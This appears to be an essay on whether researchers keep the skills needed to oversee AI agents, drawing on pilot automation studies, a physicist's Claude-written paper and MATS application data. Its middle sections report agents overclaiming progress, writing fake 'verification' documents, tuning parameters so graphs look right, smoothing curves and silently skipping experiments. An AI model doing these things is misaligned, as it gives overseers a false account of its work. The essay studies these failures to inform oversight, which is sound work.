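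### Sixteen pilots without their computers

Airline pilots have delegated more of their work than endoscopists have, and for longer. An autopilot moves the controls, and a flight management computer tracks the aircraft's position and follows a route the pilots enter before departure. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and switched off different systems to see what they could still do. The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours on average, nearly three-quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer.

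The pilots could still fly by hand, although only two ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (which shows pilots which way to steer) off. They almost never strayed from their course while approaching the airport area. They made more mistakes with speed and altitude, and missed 12 of 32 speed targets in one test of breaking off a landing and climbing away. Casner and colleagues describe this as "rustiness".

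Navigating without the flight management computer was harder. The pilots had to use radio beacons, a method they had all learned but none still practised. Only one of the 16 finished without a significant error. Seven misjudged where they should break off the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Nearly all could still operate the radio equipment, but they went wrong because they lost track of where they were and what they had to do next. Casner told Inside Science that keeping track of this is "flat-out intellectual work".

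The researchers also secretly disabled the system that warns pilots about faulty instruments, then introduced three faults. In all but one of the 48 cases, the pilot said something was wrong, but many did not identify the fault. When an altimeter gave false readings, five pilots never compared it with the other altimeters, and all five flew at the wrong altitude. When a heading indicator was wrong, only nine of the 16 pilots worked out the problem.

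For the third fault, the researchers made every airspeed indicator in the cockpit wrong in the same way, so comparing them did not help. Fifteen pilots followed the false readings until they got a warning that the aircraft was close to stalling (losing lift from flying too slowly or too steeply). Half the pilots set off this warning at least four times.

Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group that had always flown by hand, so they could not measure how much skill the pilots had lost because of automation. Some of these pilots may never have been good at diagnosing faults. But a 1971 experiment found a similar split. Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots, kept them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots' hand-eye skills held up well, while their memory for procedures and their ability to recognise abnormal situations had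 become much worse.

### The part of flying that resembles research

The pilots had less trouble flying by hand than keeping track of a complicated situation, noticing when an instrument's reading did not fit, and thinking of a way to check it. This makes the study relevant to alignment research, which requires similar thinking and almost no manual skill. A researcher who runs the probe on the original model is doing much like what a pilot does by looking at the other altimeter.

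The researcher's problem may be harder than the pilots'. Nearly all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, because an aircraft's instruments usually disagree when one fails. A researcher looking at a probe with 97% accuracy has no conflicting reading to reveal an error. The airspeed fault is closer to the researcher's situation, since every indicator gave the same false reading, just as two AI models may make the same mistake.

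Typing code is like moving an aircraft's controls, but debugging it requires researchers to keep a picture of the experiment in their heads and work out why it is going wrong. Finding the pasta bug, for example, is much more like diagnosing a faulty heading indicator than hand-flying. Researchers who delegate both typing and debugging to an agent therefore lose practice in diagnosis, even if they keep practising the interpretation of results, which is closer to navigation.

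The study also offers some support for the idea that people can delegate a task and keep the skill. As the pilots flew, an experimenter asked them about every two minutes what they were thinking about. When the flight management computer was navigating, their thoughts were on something other than the flight 20% of the time, compared with 5% when it was off. The pilots whose thoughts wandered most made the most navigation errors and set off the stall warning more often. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who keep following the flight while the computer navigates also keep the skill. A researcher could do something similar by predicting what an agent will find before reading its results.

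This is only a correlation among 16 people, and pilots who concentrate poorly might navigate badly whether or not they use automation. Cockpit automation was supposed to free pilots to follow the flight more closely, but some apparently used the time to think about other things. Casner and colleagues doubt that people can get much better at paying attention to a system that seldom fails. A research agent that still fails at about half of longer tasks may be easier to supervise attentively than one that fails once a month.

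### Experts had the skill to begin with

These endoscopists and pilots had all learned to work without automation before they began to rely on it, so the studies are about deskilling, not never-skilling. Casner and colleagues warn that their findings depend on pilots having mastered hand-flying at the start, and might not hold if future training emphasizes it less.

Beginners could be worse off than these experts. The pilots probably kept their hand-flying skill because they had once practised it until it was automatic, and a beginner has no such skill to keep. But a beginner may build better habits with AI from the start, while an expert used to searching alone may adapt badly to it.

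The evidence from endoscopy trainees is thin but not discouraging. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared endoscopists trained with and without AI, and reports that the AI-trained group later did better colonoscopies. But it used existing records and covered only six endoscopists. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* combines five randomised trials with 3,158 patients, in which AI helped less experienced endoscopists find more adenomas while they were using it. It identifies how training with AI affects later unaided work as the priority question for research. Even the less experienced Norwegians had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, so they were not complete beginners either.

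### Practice that airlines have to provide

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift. If that sounded laughable, she wrote, operators would need practice on a simulator. Aviation has since adopted both ideas, although the United States requires only the simulator practice.

A US federal rule (eCFR, *Pilots*) requires airline pilots to practise flying by hand in a full flight simulator. Every 24 months, they must practise flying very slowly, flying without reliable airspeed readings, and arriving and departing on instruments. They must also practise recovering from a full stall and from an upset, in which the aircraft is at a dangerous angle or speed, every 24 months, and from a bounced landing every 36. The rule dates from 2013, but airlines did not have to comply until March 2019, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

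Practicing manual flying on ordinary flights is voluntary. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), guidance from the US aviation regulator, recommends that airlines identify suitable opportunities for pilots to fly by hand during normal operations. It also says that every pilot, including the one who is only monitoring, should be fully capable of flying the aircraft manually.

*Update on U.S. Flight Path Management Advisory Circular* (2022), a U.S. paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization, justifies this approach by calling manual flight "the foundation upon which other technical flying skills are built". People who want junior researchers to write their own code make a similar claim about debugging. Casner and colleagues' results give only limited support to the claim about flying, because their pilots could still fly by hand but had trouble with navigation and diagnosis.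 Hand-flying may be necessary for learning those other skills, but keeping it up does not seem to be enough to maintain them.

It is unclear how well the required practice works. Serious airline accidents are so rare that accident figures could hardly show an effect. In Casner and colleagues' study, seven pilots said their airline's regular training at least sometimes included practice with puzzling instrument readings, but they handled the three faults no better than the others. The group was small and was tested years before the US rule took effect. Casner and colleagues think the training may have covered only a few familiar faults. A pilot who knows that a session includes an airspeed failure does not have to notice or diagnose it.

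Bainbridge anticipated this problem. Because nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, she wanted training to teach general strategies rather than responses to particular faults. For alignment researchers, this would mean learning to ask what else could produce a given result, as well as how to run a probe on the original model. Mentors could give them practice by mixing flawed results with an agent's real ones without warning. But Bainbridge advised against deliberately making an automatic system fail more often, because its operators would stop trusting it. This loss of trust is a smaller drawback in alignment research, where trusting the system too much is one of the main dangers.

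An alignment researcher who already knows how to debug could do one project a year by hand and delegate the rest. Aviation offers less guidance for newcomers, because its refresher training is meant for pilots who first learned to fly by hand, as all 16 pilots in the simulator study had.

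## What expertise adds when AI does the research work

The pilots in the simulator study knew where the aircraft was supposed to be. When an AI system does research, often nobody knows the right answer yet, so the person overseeing it has to judge from the work itself whether to believe the result. Few people have tested whether this judgment takes skill learned by doing similar work, but some have described problems they caught in an agent's research, or why they couldn't check it.

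### A physics paper written by prompting

In December 2025, the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz set out to produce a research paper solely by typing instructions to Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Under the rules he describes in *Vibe physics* (Schwartz, 2026), he could not edit files or paste in his own calculations, but he could paste in calculations by OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini.

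He picked the kind of problem he would give a second-year graduate student, with an established method and a clear end point, and he was confident he could solve it himself. When an electron and a positron collide, they can produce a spray of particles, and physicists describe its shape with a number called the C-parameter. It is 0 if the particles fly apart along a single line and 1 if they spread evenly in all directions. With only three particles, it can be at most 3/4. At that value the simplest prediction drops suddenly to zero, and the next approximation goes to infinity just above it. Repairing the prediction takes a long, technical calculation that adds up the problematic terms from every level of approximation.

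When Schwartz asked for the whole paper in a single prompt, every leading model failed. He then had three models draft a plan of 102 tasks and had Claude work through the tasks. After three days, Claude had completed 65 of them and written a 20-page draft. The draft soon looked professional, with plausible equations and graphs that matched expectations. When Schwartz read it closely, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the graphs match instead of looking for its errors.

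The project took two weeks, 110 drafts and 50 to 60 hours of Schwartz's time. He estimates he would have needed three to five months without AI, or one to two years with a student. According to *The ‘atomic bomb’ of AI-driven science* (Pattison, 2026), he also checked Claude's work with his own calculations, which he did not show to Claude. So he delegated the implementation but kept doing some of the physics himself.

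### How Schwartz found the errors

Schwartz doesn't always explain what made him suspicious, so the knowledge listed in this table is partly inference.

| What Claude did | How the error came to light | What a checker had to know |
|---|---|---|
| Announced that a stage was finished after 7 of its 14 tasks | Schwartz looked at the plan | How to count |
| Put formulas in the paper that did not match its own notes | He told Claude to compare the paper with each file of notes | That agents make this mistake |
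| Wrote "verification" documents containing coefficients that were not in the paper | He compared them with the paper | What a real verification looks like |
| Left a large source of uncertainty out of a graph and smoothed the curve | The graph looked too good | What the error band should include |
| Did not know how to test its results | He named the standard checks, and each one revealed bugs | The field's usual checks |
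| Assumed without proof how faint radiation changes the C-parameter | The setup seemed wrong, so he asked for a fresh derivation | The geometry of the C-parameter |
| Left out terms that GPT and Gemini also missed | He went through the calculation himself | How to do the calculation |
| Copied part of the central formula from a different physical system | He spent hours checking it | Which parts of the formula depend on the system |

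A careful person who knew no physics could have found the first few of these errors. The standard checks need more knowledge, but somebody could list them for a beginner. In Collins's terms, such a list is relational knowledge. Schwartz says a student who didn't know how to do the checks might take two weeks over each, while Claude did each in about five minutes once Schwartz had named it.

The mistake in the central formula was the most serious, because every later result depended on it. The formula splits the prediction into separate parts for the initial collision, the jets (narrow streams of particles) and the faint radiation around them. Claude's version looked natural, and Schwartz missed the mistake at first. Once he found it, Claude fixed it after a two-sentence prompt. *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (Schwartz, 2026), published in January,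 contains the corrected formula. It describes the jets in a new way, counting only their motion out of the plane in which the three jets lie.

A checker could have caught the mistake about faint radiation with much less work. The C-parameter depends on three numbers that add up to 1 and describe how much of the particles' momentum lies along each of three perpendicular directions:

C = 3(λ₁λ₂ + λ₂λ₃ + λ₃λ₁)

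If all the particles lie in one plane, λ₃ is zero and C equals 3λ₁(1 − λ₁), which is never more than 3/4. An extra particle in that plane can't push C above that limit, however much energy it has. But Claude had assumed that C rises in proportion to the radiation's energy. Someone who understood the definition of C could have seen the problem with two lines of algebra and no code.

Checking Claude's work with other models helped, but not always. GPT solved an integral that Claude had got wrong, and Schwartz took agreement among the three models as a good sign. But he found a few places where all three had missed the same terms. A beginner who relied on the models' agreement would have left those errors in the paper.

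In ergosphere's *The machines are fine. I'm worried about us* (2026), an astrophysicist argues that Schwartz caught the errors only because he had spent decades doing such calculations the hard way. The astrophysicist imagines two students who each publish a decent paper in their first year. Alice does her own reading and debugging and gets stuck along the way, while Bob has an agent do the work for him. The astrophysicist writes that if Bob had supervised Claude in Schwartz's place, the paper would have been wrong and nobody involved would have known.

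That seems likely for the central formula, at least with the model Schwartz used. It is less clear that hand calculation made the difference. Schwartz has also taught the subject, written a textbook on it and supervised students who made similar mistakes, and his account can't separate the effects of these experiences. The private calculations are better evidence for the astrophysicist's view, since Schwartz could not have made them without knowing how to do the work himself.

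### Advice for students who would have done the work

Schwartz calls the tedious parts of the project, such as running simulations and fitting curves, one of the main ways graduate students learn. He was relieved to hand them over to AI, but he does not suggest what students should do instead.

He advises students to take AI models seriously and learn what they do well and badly. He also suggests that those who want a scientific career look into experimental fields, where people still have to do physical work such as tightening a bolt by feel inside a vacuum chamber. That suggestion is little help to a new alignment researcher, whose experiments are nearly all software.

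Schwartz thinks AI models lack taste, a sense of which research directions might lead somewhere, and that people get it from long experience. If he is right, students need a way to get that experience, and the advice doesn't give them one. But most of the errors he caught concerned whether a result was true, which is closer to what Nanda calls tactical taste than to a sense of research direction.

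By March 2026, Schwartz was using AI in all of his research and usually had four or five projects running at once. He felt he was learning a great deal every day, and most of his attempts at ambitious problems were failing. This fits the argument for speed, which is that researchers get more attempts and faster feedback. But he could already tell a failure from a success. He had also gone back to writing his papers himself, because writing helps him think.

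Schwartz's estimates suggest one difference from robotic surgery, which is that he never needed the student's labour. The project would have taken him a few months alone and at least a year with a student. If professors like him have always lost time by teaching, a faster AI assistant doesn't remove their reason to teach, though it does increase the time they lose. Data & Society's *Could This Be the Last Generation of Graduate Students?* (2026) quotes a warning that scientists who use AI systems as "proxy graduate students" may be putting new researchers' training at risk.

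At the panel Pattison reports on, the Harvard mathematician Michael Brenner predicted that students would no longer be able to earn a PhD for boring projects that machines can do faster, and would have to work on more important questions. That could be good for science but hard on beginners. Schwartz gives second-year students safe projects so that he can check every step and correct them quickly. A student who began with an open question would get less of this help, and would have to find an agent's mistakes as well as their own.

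### Thirty-six hours of results that nobody could vouch for

An amateur who does interpretability research in a few spare hours a week had a worse experience with a slightly newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. The project was about soft prompts, which are lists of numbers that researchers feed into a language model in place of words and adjust until the model behaves in a certain way. The amateur wanted to know whether one could break a soft prompt down into a weighted mix of ordinary, readable prompts that faithfully represents it.

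The agent worked for about 36 hours, mostly running inefficient training code, and the amateur was present for a couple of those hours. It produced a huge amount of output and a research log that mostly looked solid. But when the amateur tried to write up the results, they couldn't be confident in any of them. Some scripts only loosely matched their descriptions in the log, and the agent had often skipped obvious follow-up experiments without mentioning it. The amateur found no mistakes in most of what they checked, but they found enough surprises to distrust the rest.

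They would first have had to compare each claim in the log with the script behind it. This is slow, and harder in an unfamiliar field. But it mostly requires reading code, and a second agent could do much of it.

Finding the missing experiments is harder. One useful control would be to make a soft prompt out of known ordinary prompts and check whether the method recovers them. Another would be to run the method on random numbers. If that produced an equally readable mix of prompts, the readable words would be weak evidence of what a real soft prompt means. As with the painkiller probe, an agent could easily run either control, but the amateur would have had to think of it.

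Spot checks can't replace this. If someone thoroughly checks ten results picked at random and finds nothing wrong, the true share of faulty results could still be as high as 26%. At that rate, ten clean results in a row would happen about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). Even that figure holds only if the checker would recognise every fault, and the amateur was sure they would miss some.

The two projects differed in more than the expertise of the people running them. Schwartz spent more than 50 hours supervising, compared with about two for the amateur. He had also chosen a problem with a known method, while the amateur's question was open. Perhaps the amateur could have rescued the project with another 50 hours of careful reading, or Schwartz might have published nonsense if he had stopped after two. Both accounts fit the view that somebody has to spend a lot of time checking, and expertise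 may mainly reduce the time needed.

The amateur at least knew enough to distrust the results. On his blog, 4 gravitons, the science writer and former physicist Matt von Hippel complains about readers who send him claimed physics breakthroughs made with AI. He reasons that people who don't know which specialists could evaluate their result probably don't read papers in the field, and so can't evaluate it themselves. A beginner in alignment research who doubts an agent's output, as the amateur did, is probably safer than one who trusts the same output, as those readers do.

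### What Anthropic's staff kept for themselves

The people who build these models also checked most of what they delegated, at least in 2025. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers that August and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*. On average they used Claude in 59% of their work and thought it made them 50% more productive. More than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work, though they may have differed on whether that meant work that needed no checking or only a quick look.

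They mostly delegated tasks whose results were easy to check, and kept high-level design and decisions that required taste for themselves. A security engineer described one of Claude's proposals as "really smart in the dangerous way", like something a talented junior colleague might suggest. Someone without experience would not have recognised the problem.

The term "paradox of supervision" comes from this study. It means that using AI may wear away the coding skills needed to supervise it, and Bainbridge had already described much the same problem in industrial plants. One employee worried less about losing the skills themselves than about no longer being able to use AI safely. Another said that people who debug a difficult problem by hand read a lot of code and documentation that turns out to be irrelevant, but that this reading teaches them how the whole system works. Claude goes straight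 to the bug, so its user learns less about the rest of the system.

A senior engineer who had learned to program "the hard way" usually knew what Claude's answer should look like. This engineer thought someone earlier in their career would need a lot of deliberate effort to keep learning and not just accept what the model produced.

One employee took 80 to 90% of their questions to Claude, although about half of the staff said collaboration within their team had not changed. A senior engineer was sad that junior people came with questions less often, but said they got better answers and learned faster. This is a fairly strong point for delegation because it comes from someone who missed being asked, but it is only an impression. Claude's answer also doesn't include what a colleague would have noticed about the code while answering.

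Some staff thought the lost skills would not matter. One engineer admitted that their skills were fading but said "they could come back" if needed. A beginner who never had those skills can't count on that. Another engineer thought getting rusty was only worth worrying about if programming would someday return to what it was before AI, which they doubted. A third compared the change to what happened with linked lists, a basic way of storing data that programmers once had to build themselves and modern languages now provide. This engineer was glad to have learned how linked lists work but no longer cared about such details. Others said they learned faster because they could test more ideas.

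Anthropic cautions that the survey was not anonymous, that the respondents were all judging their own employer's product, and that the interviewees were the first 53 people to respond. The models have also changed. *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* (Osmani, 2026) reports that by November 2026, Claude was writing and reviewing about 90% of the code of the team that makes Claude Code. This figure covers a single team and doesn't measure the same thing as the survey, but it suggests that people now read much less of the code themselves.

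The team relies heavily on automated tests that require agents to show evidence that their code works. For example, an end-to-end test runs a whole program as a user would, and a differential test compares the results of two versions. These tests work well when somebody can specify what the program should do. Nobody can write an equally simple test for whether the painkiller probe detects concealment, because deciding what counts as evidence is most of the research.

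### Expertise in 400,000 coding sessions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) uses records of what people did rather than interviews. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, the user made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it.

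Claude read the transcript of each session and rated how expert the user seemed at the task, on a five-point scale from novice to expert. It considered how precisely people gave instructions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude more than it corrected them. An accountant who has never used Python can be rated an expert if they tell Claude exactly which rules a script for reconciling accounts must follow and notice when it mishandles an unusual case. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner.

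Novices' sessions ended in "verified success" 15% of the time, compared with 28 to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Verified success means that the session achieved what the user wanted and left firm evidence of it, such as passing tests. The gap was proportionally smaller for sessions that were at least partly successful, which made up 77% of novices' sessions and 91 to 92% of those by intermediate users and above.

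The differences were larger in sessions where something went wrong, for example when a test failed or the user became frustrated. Experts still reached verified success in 15% of these sessions and novices in 4%. Novices gave up with no code written in 19% of them, compared with 5 to 7% for everyone else.

Most of the benefit came from getting past the novice stage. If alignment research works the same way, newcomers might need only a modest amount of hands-on work before delegating the rest. That would make the worry about early delegation much easier to address. A few months of coding by hand takes far less time than the years Schwartz spent on physics.

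A background in programming mattered less than knowledge of the task. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. Each of the ten largest occupational groups was within seven percentage points of the software group.

These results are weaker evidence about oversight than they seem. Claude judged both the user's expertise and the session's success from the same transcript. If a session was going badly and Claude had to keep correcting the user, it would probably have rated that user's expertise lower, so failure could lead to a low rating just as low expertise could lead to failure. Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of task, subject, estimated value and month, and controlled for whether users worked in software, but it could not control for general ability or patience.

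The study also can't show whether successful users were right to be satisfied. If the painkiller researcher got a probe with 97% accuracy, thanked the agent and saved the code, the session would probably count as a verified success. A session in which an expert doubted the probe and ended the day without an answer might count as a failure.

### Concepts or coding practice

The accountant's example and the algebra that would have exposed Claude's mistake about faint radiation both support the view that overseers need concepts more than coding practice. On that view, a newcomer to alignment should learn what a probe can and can't detect, study experimental design, and let an agent write the scripts.

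But the accountant probably learned about unusual cases by doing accounts rather than reading about them. The equivalent in alignment research is running experiments on models, which until recently meant writing code. The Claude Code study shows that knowledge of a field can make up for a lack of programming experience, but it doesn't show how people acquire that knowledge in a field where the work is largely programming.

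Von Hippel considers a similar objection in 4 gravitons' *What AI Physicists Are Missing and What They Aren’t* (2026). In the eighteenth century, Leonhard Euler worked out long strings of digits by hand. Students now leave this to computers and don't seem worse off, so perhaps they can leave research calculations to AI too. Von Hippel replies that programming a calculation teaches some of the same skills as doing it by hand, because both force people to be specific and show them what follows from each detail. People who prompt an AI need those skills to check its answer, but prompting is a worse way to learn them, because people can't predict what a given prompt will do.

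He offers no data, but the explanation fits the Trio experiment, in which people who used the assistant fell furthest behind on debugging questions. It also suggests another prediction exercise for beginners who delegate. The painkiller researcher could change one rule for generating the data, predict how the probe's accuracy would change, and then have the agent run both versions.

Experts also differ from novices in ways that have nothing to do with practice. People who are good at noticing errors may be more likely to become physics professors. Schwartz, the paper's only named author, had a reputation to protect, while the amateur was only writing a blog post. No one in these cases was randomly assigned to learn by hand or to delegate, so the cases can show what an overseer needed to know but are only weak evidence of how overseers learn it.

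### Would a newer model make the same mistakes?

Schwartz's project is a year old, and the models have improved greatly since. In August 2026, von Hippel challenged AI companies to solve a problem from his old field that he expected to need a lot of computing power. *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (von Hippel, 2026) reports that the challenge was met within about a month.

The problem was to calculate how six particles scatter in a simplified theory that physicists use to test new methods. Physicists approach the exact answer through successive corrections called loops, and the record was eight. *仅用数天时间，大模型Claude完成散射振幅九圈计算* (张, 2026), a report in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, says that two Anthropic physicists gave a newer public model, Claude Fable 5.1, a single prompt describing the problem. After that they only asked for progress reports every few hours. The model ran for days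 and calculated the ninth loop by two independent routes, which agreed on all of the more than 100,000 coefficients. Lance Dixon, whose team had set the record, verified the result separately. Each route cost between one and two thousand dollars.

Schwartz had needed 110 drafts and constant supervision nine months earlier. In 4 gravitons' *It Got to My Field* (2026), von Hippel doubts that Anthropic could have managed the nine-loop calculation even six months before. Anthropic paid him for his article about the calculation, and he had not seen the model's logs. But he found the company's account plausible, and other scientists can try similar problems with the same model.

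This result weakens the case that an overseer must be able to do the work. No expert had to notice a suspicious term or name the standard checks for the model. But the calculation followed a recipe that physicists had refined over several papers, and von Hippel notes that the answer was unusually easy to verify. Experts had also chosen the problem. Von Hippel advises AI companies to consult specialists before they attempt another one, partly to make sure they have a plan for checking the result.

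The astrophysicist who invented Alice and Bob thinks that stronger models will only widen the range of problems that need a competent supervisor, and will make it harder to notice when there isn't one. The claim that models will always need a supervisor looks too strong after the nine-loop calculation. The claim about noticing is more convincing, because people find it hard to closely watch a system that rarely fails, whether in research or in a cockpit.

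Whether better models make up for weaker supervisors depends on how fast the models improve and how fast the supervisors' skills decline. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in 20% of projects, and an experienced researcher catches four out of five of these mistakes. Then 4% of projects end with an uncaught mistake. If a later agent makes such mistakes in only 5% of projects, but a researcher who has always delegated catches just one in five, the figure is still 4%. If the mistakes became rarer still, research would be more reliable than before, even with supervisors who know less.

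This calculation covers only honest mistakes. A deceptive model would not make fewer misleading claims as it became more capable, and its claims might become more convincing. Alignment researchers also rarely have 100,000 coefficients to compare between two independent methods.

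## What the MATS fellowship reports about taste and AI use

Many alignment researchers learn to judge results during a fellowship of a few months. The largest is MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), which had places for 120 fellows and 100 mentors in summer 2026. According to MATS, the mentors come from organisations such as Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute. Fellows work full-time on a research project for up to 12 weeks and meet their mentor for at least an hour a week. Many then stay for another 6 to 12 months. MATS also employs research managers, who see most fellows weekly and help them when they get stuck. According to *Applying to MATS*, fellows rethink their project idea in the early weeks and learn what good progress looks like in open-ended research.

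Even before coding agents could run most of an experiment, fellows felt that they gained research taste more slowly than knowledge. The 63 people in the winter 2023–24 cohort estimated their improvement on ten-point scales. The average gains were +1.93 for breadth of knowledge, +1.53 for depth of technical skills and +1.35 for research taste. Nobody tested these estimates, and people who have just finished a programme they enjoyed may overrate their progress. No later cohort's ratings are available for comparison, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

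### What employers told MATS

In late 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety. They reported that senior engineers used coding agents far more effectively than junior ones. Seniors noticed when an agent's code was poorly designed and told the agent what to change. Juniors often accepted the code uncritically and built on it until somebody had to rewrite the whole thing.

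Teichman calls research taste perhaps the "most essential and elusive skill" for technical work. He means the ability to find promising directions, choose a project of the right size and set priorities without constant guidance. The organisations expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors for technical execution, and more people who have taste and can direct AI systems.

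But when Teichman interviewed them, they still mostly wanted what MATS calls iterators, who quickly run experiments on somebody else's research agenda. In a later reply to a reader, MATS said that laboratories expected AI to replace much of this work within a few years and now wanted "Iterators with extreme research taste". Running experiments for somebody else is how many beginners have practised the short feedback loops that Nanda recommends starting with. If employers stop paying for that work, they may still want beginners to have the judgment it helped them develop.

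The shortage of senior researchers makes this worse, because organisations that can't supervise juniors hire people who need little supervision. Several organisations wanted longer trials of candidates, because a three-month fellowship was often too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who executes well only under close supervision. Agents probably make this harder, since a fellow can now execute well with little help from a mentor by relying heavily on an agent.

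Teichman describes his report as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. He doesn't say how many of the 23 people had seen juniors accept bad code, and the remark is about engineering more than research. Juniors also made more mistakes than seniors before AI, so we can't conclude from the remark that delegation stopped anyone from learning. As for the forecasts, a reader asked how accurate MATS's similar 2024 report had proved, and MATS had not formally checked.

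### A test of research taste

MATS has also tried to measure taste directly. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort, and many of the research groups that run experiments gave their applicants a taste test that presented a fictional scenario about nanobots and asked them to evaluate a research direction. One applicant's account, *My MATS 11.0 Application Experience*, describes a similar test for the autumn cohort. It took about an hour and a half, and applicants had to propose hypotheses about a fictional situation and decide which follow-ups to do first. The applicant thought the test was meant to check whether people could reason well without becoming overconfident or relying on irrelevant information. That is much closer to interpreting the painkiller probe's 97% than any of the programming quizzes were.

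The results come from an unsigned analysis dated 10 May 2026, apparently by MATS (2026) but hosted outside its website. MATS tells winter 2027 applicants on its application page that it assesses research taste and technical implementation. This confirms that such tests exist, but it doesn't confirm the numbers in the analysis.

There are other reasons for caution. References to "project memory" suggest that a coding agent did part of the analysis. A software bug would have emptied the column recording which applicants the mentors wanted, but it was caught before the main work began. At least one written conclusion is wrong. According to the text of MATS's *Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships*, successful applicants did "visibly" better than unsuccessful ones on a separate policy writing test, but the table above it gives both groups the same average, 3.2, and the same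 median, 3.5. A reader who delegated the analysis and read only the conclusions would have missed this. The tables are probably more reliable than the text, but they could contain hidden mistakes.

The tables cover 393 people who took the taste test. The main question was whether their scores predicted which applicants the mentors would rank. An applicant counts as ranked if at least one research group put them on its list of people it wanted. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* measures this with the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen ranked applicant has a higher test score than a randomly chosen unranked one, counting ties as half. The AUC is 0.5 for a test that does no better than chance and 1 for a perfect test.

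The taste test's AUC was 0.634, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.570 to 0.694. This means that in a random pair of one ranked and one unranked applicant, the ranked applicant would have the higher score about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Ranked applicants averaged 54.2 points and the others 50.4, and the two groups' scores overlapped a great deal.

| Result on the taste test | Applicants | Share whom mentors ranked | Average score |
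|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 47% | 64.4 |
| Meets expectations | 173 | 28% | 53.2 |
| Near expectations | 91 | 21% | 45.9 |
| Below expectations | 50 | 12% | 34.6 |
| "Cheated" (misuse of AI) | 24 | 12% | 64.2 |

Leaving aside the last row, mentors ranked a larger share of applicants in each higher tier. Applicants in the top tier were about four times as likely to be ranked as those in the bottom tier. But the mentors seem to have known the scores, and some may have ranked applicants because they scored high. That would make the test look better at predicting mentors' choices than it was.

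Being chosen by a mentor also doesn't guarantee that a fellow will do good research. The analysis couldn't compare the scores with the fellows' performance because the summer cohort had not yet been evaluated. For now, the test shows only that mentors and test graders agree somewhat about who looks promising.

### What a correlation of 0.03 can show

MATS also gave each applicant for empirical research a composite score, based on an AI model's grading of their application materials. Research skills counted for 50% of the score, technical execution for 35% and soft skills for 15%. The composite predicted mentors' rankings about as well as the taste test did, with an AUC of 0.624 among the same applicants. The two scores were almost uncorrelated, with a correlation coefficient of 0.03.

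This looks like evidence against the idea that taste comes from technical practice. If writing and debugging experiments build taste, people with stronger technical records should have more of it, and the composite should reflect that at least a little.

However, only about a third of the composite measures technical skill. Half of it is meant to measure research skills, which are presumably related to research taste, so a correlation near zero casts as much doubt on the two measures as on the value of coding. Perhaps the AI grader gave higher scores for impressive publications, or the nanobot scenario tested a narrow kind of reasoning. The taste test does seem fairly consistent, since its two parts had a correlation of 0.64.

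The applicants who reached the stage with the taste test, about 600 of the 2,200, had also been selected for their high composite scores. Their composites differ less than those of the full pool, which makes any relationship with taste harder to detect. Keeping the top 27% of a bell-shaped distribution cuts its spread roughly in half, which would shrink a correlation of 0.3 among all applicants to about 0.16, and one of 0.2 to about 0.10. With 393 people, a correlation of 0.10 could appear as 0.03 by chance, but a correlation of 0.16 would be less likely to. Selection could therefore hide a weak relationship between taste and the composite, but probably not a strong one.

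Some applicants reached this stage by other routes, which complicates the estimate. Applicants who get through with a weak technical record often have another strength, such as unusually good ideas. Among those selected, weaker programmers could therefore seem to have better taste even if programming skill and taste were unrelated, or slightly related, among all applicants.

The test was also optional, because each research group decided whether to use it. Applicants who took it had an average composite of 2.68, compared with 2.25 for those who did not, and mentors ranked 26% of them, compared with 11% of the others. This selection narrows the range of applicants further. As in the dispute over deliberate practice, a skill that everyone in a group already has can't explain much about who in the group is best. The result is least informative about complete beginners, the people the worry is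 about.

MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compared applicants' scores on a general programming test from the company CodeSignal with mentors' later ratings of fellows in three earlier cohorts. The scores predicted who was admitted, with AUCs of 0.70 to 0.78, but did not predict mentors' ratings of those admitted. The correlations with the ratings were −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02, with 57 to 71 fellows in each cohort.

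Selection distorts these figures in the same way, because fellows admitted with low coding scores must have had other strengths. The mentors also rated domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its mission, but not taste by name. Coding scores failed to predict the mentors' ratings, and all the application data together explained only 8% to 34% of the differences in them, according to MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*.

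Still, the pattern held in all three cohorts, which makes it hard to argue that more coding ability always makes a better junior researcher. It fits the view that people need enough coding ability to run experiments, and that other abilities matter more beyond that point. The autumn applicant scored 435 out of 600 on the coding assessment, thought this was near the bottom, and got a place in a group run by OpenAI's safety team. None of this shows how much coding practice is enough, or whether someone who has never debugged an experiment could do without that practice.

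### When the answers come from AI

The 24 applicants whom MATS flagged for misusing AI averaged 64.2 points, almost the same as the top tier. Mentors put only three of them on their lists. The mentors may have held the misuse against the other 21, so their choices don't show that those applicants lacked taste.

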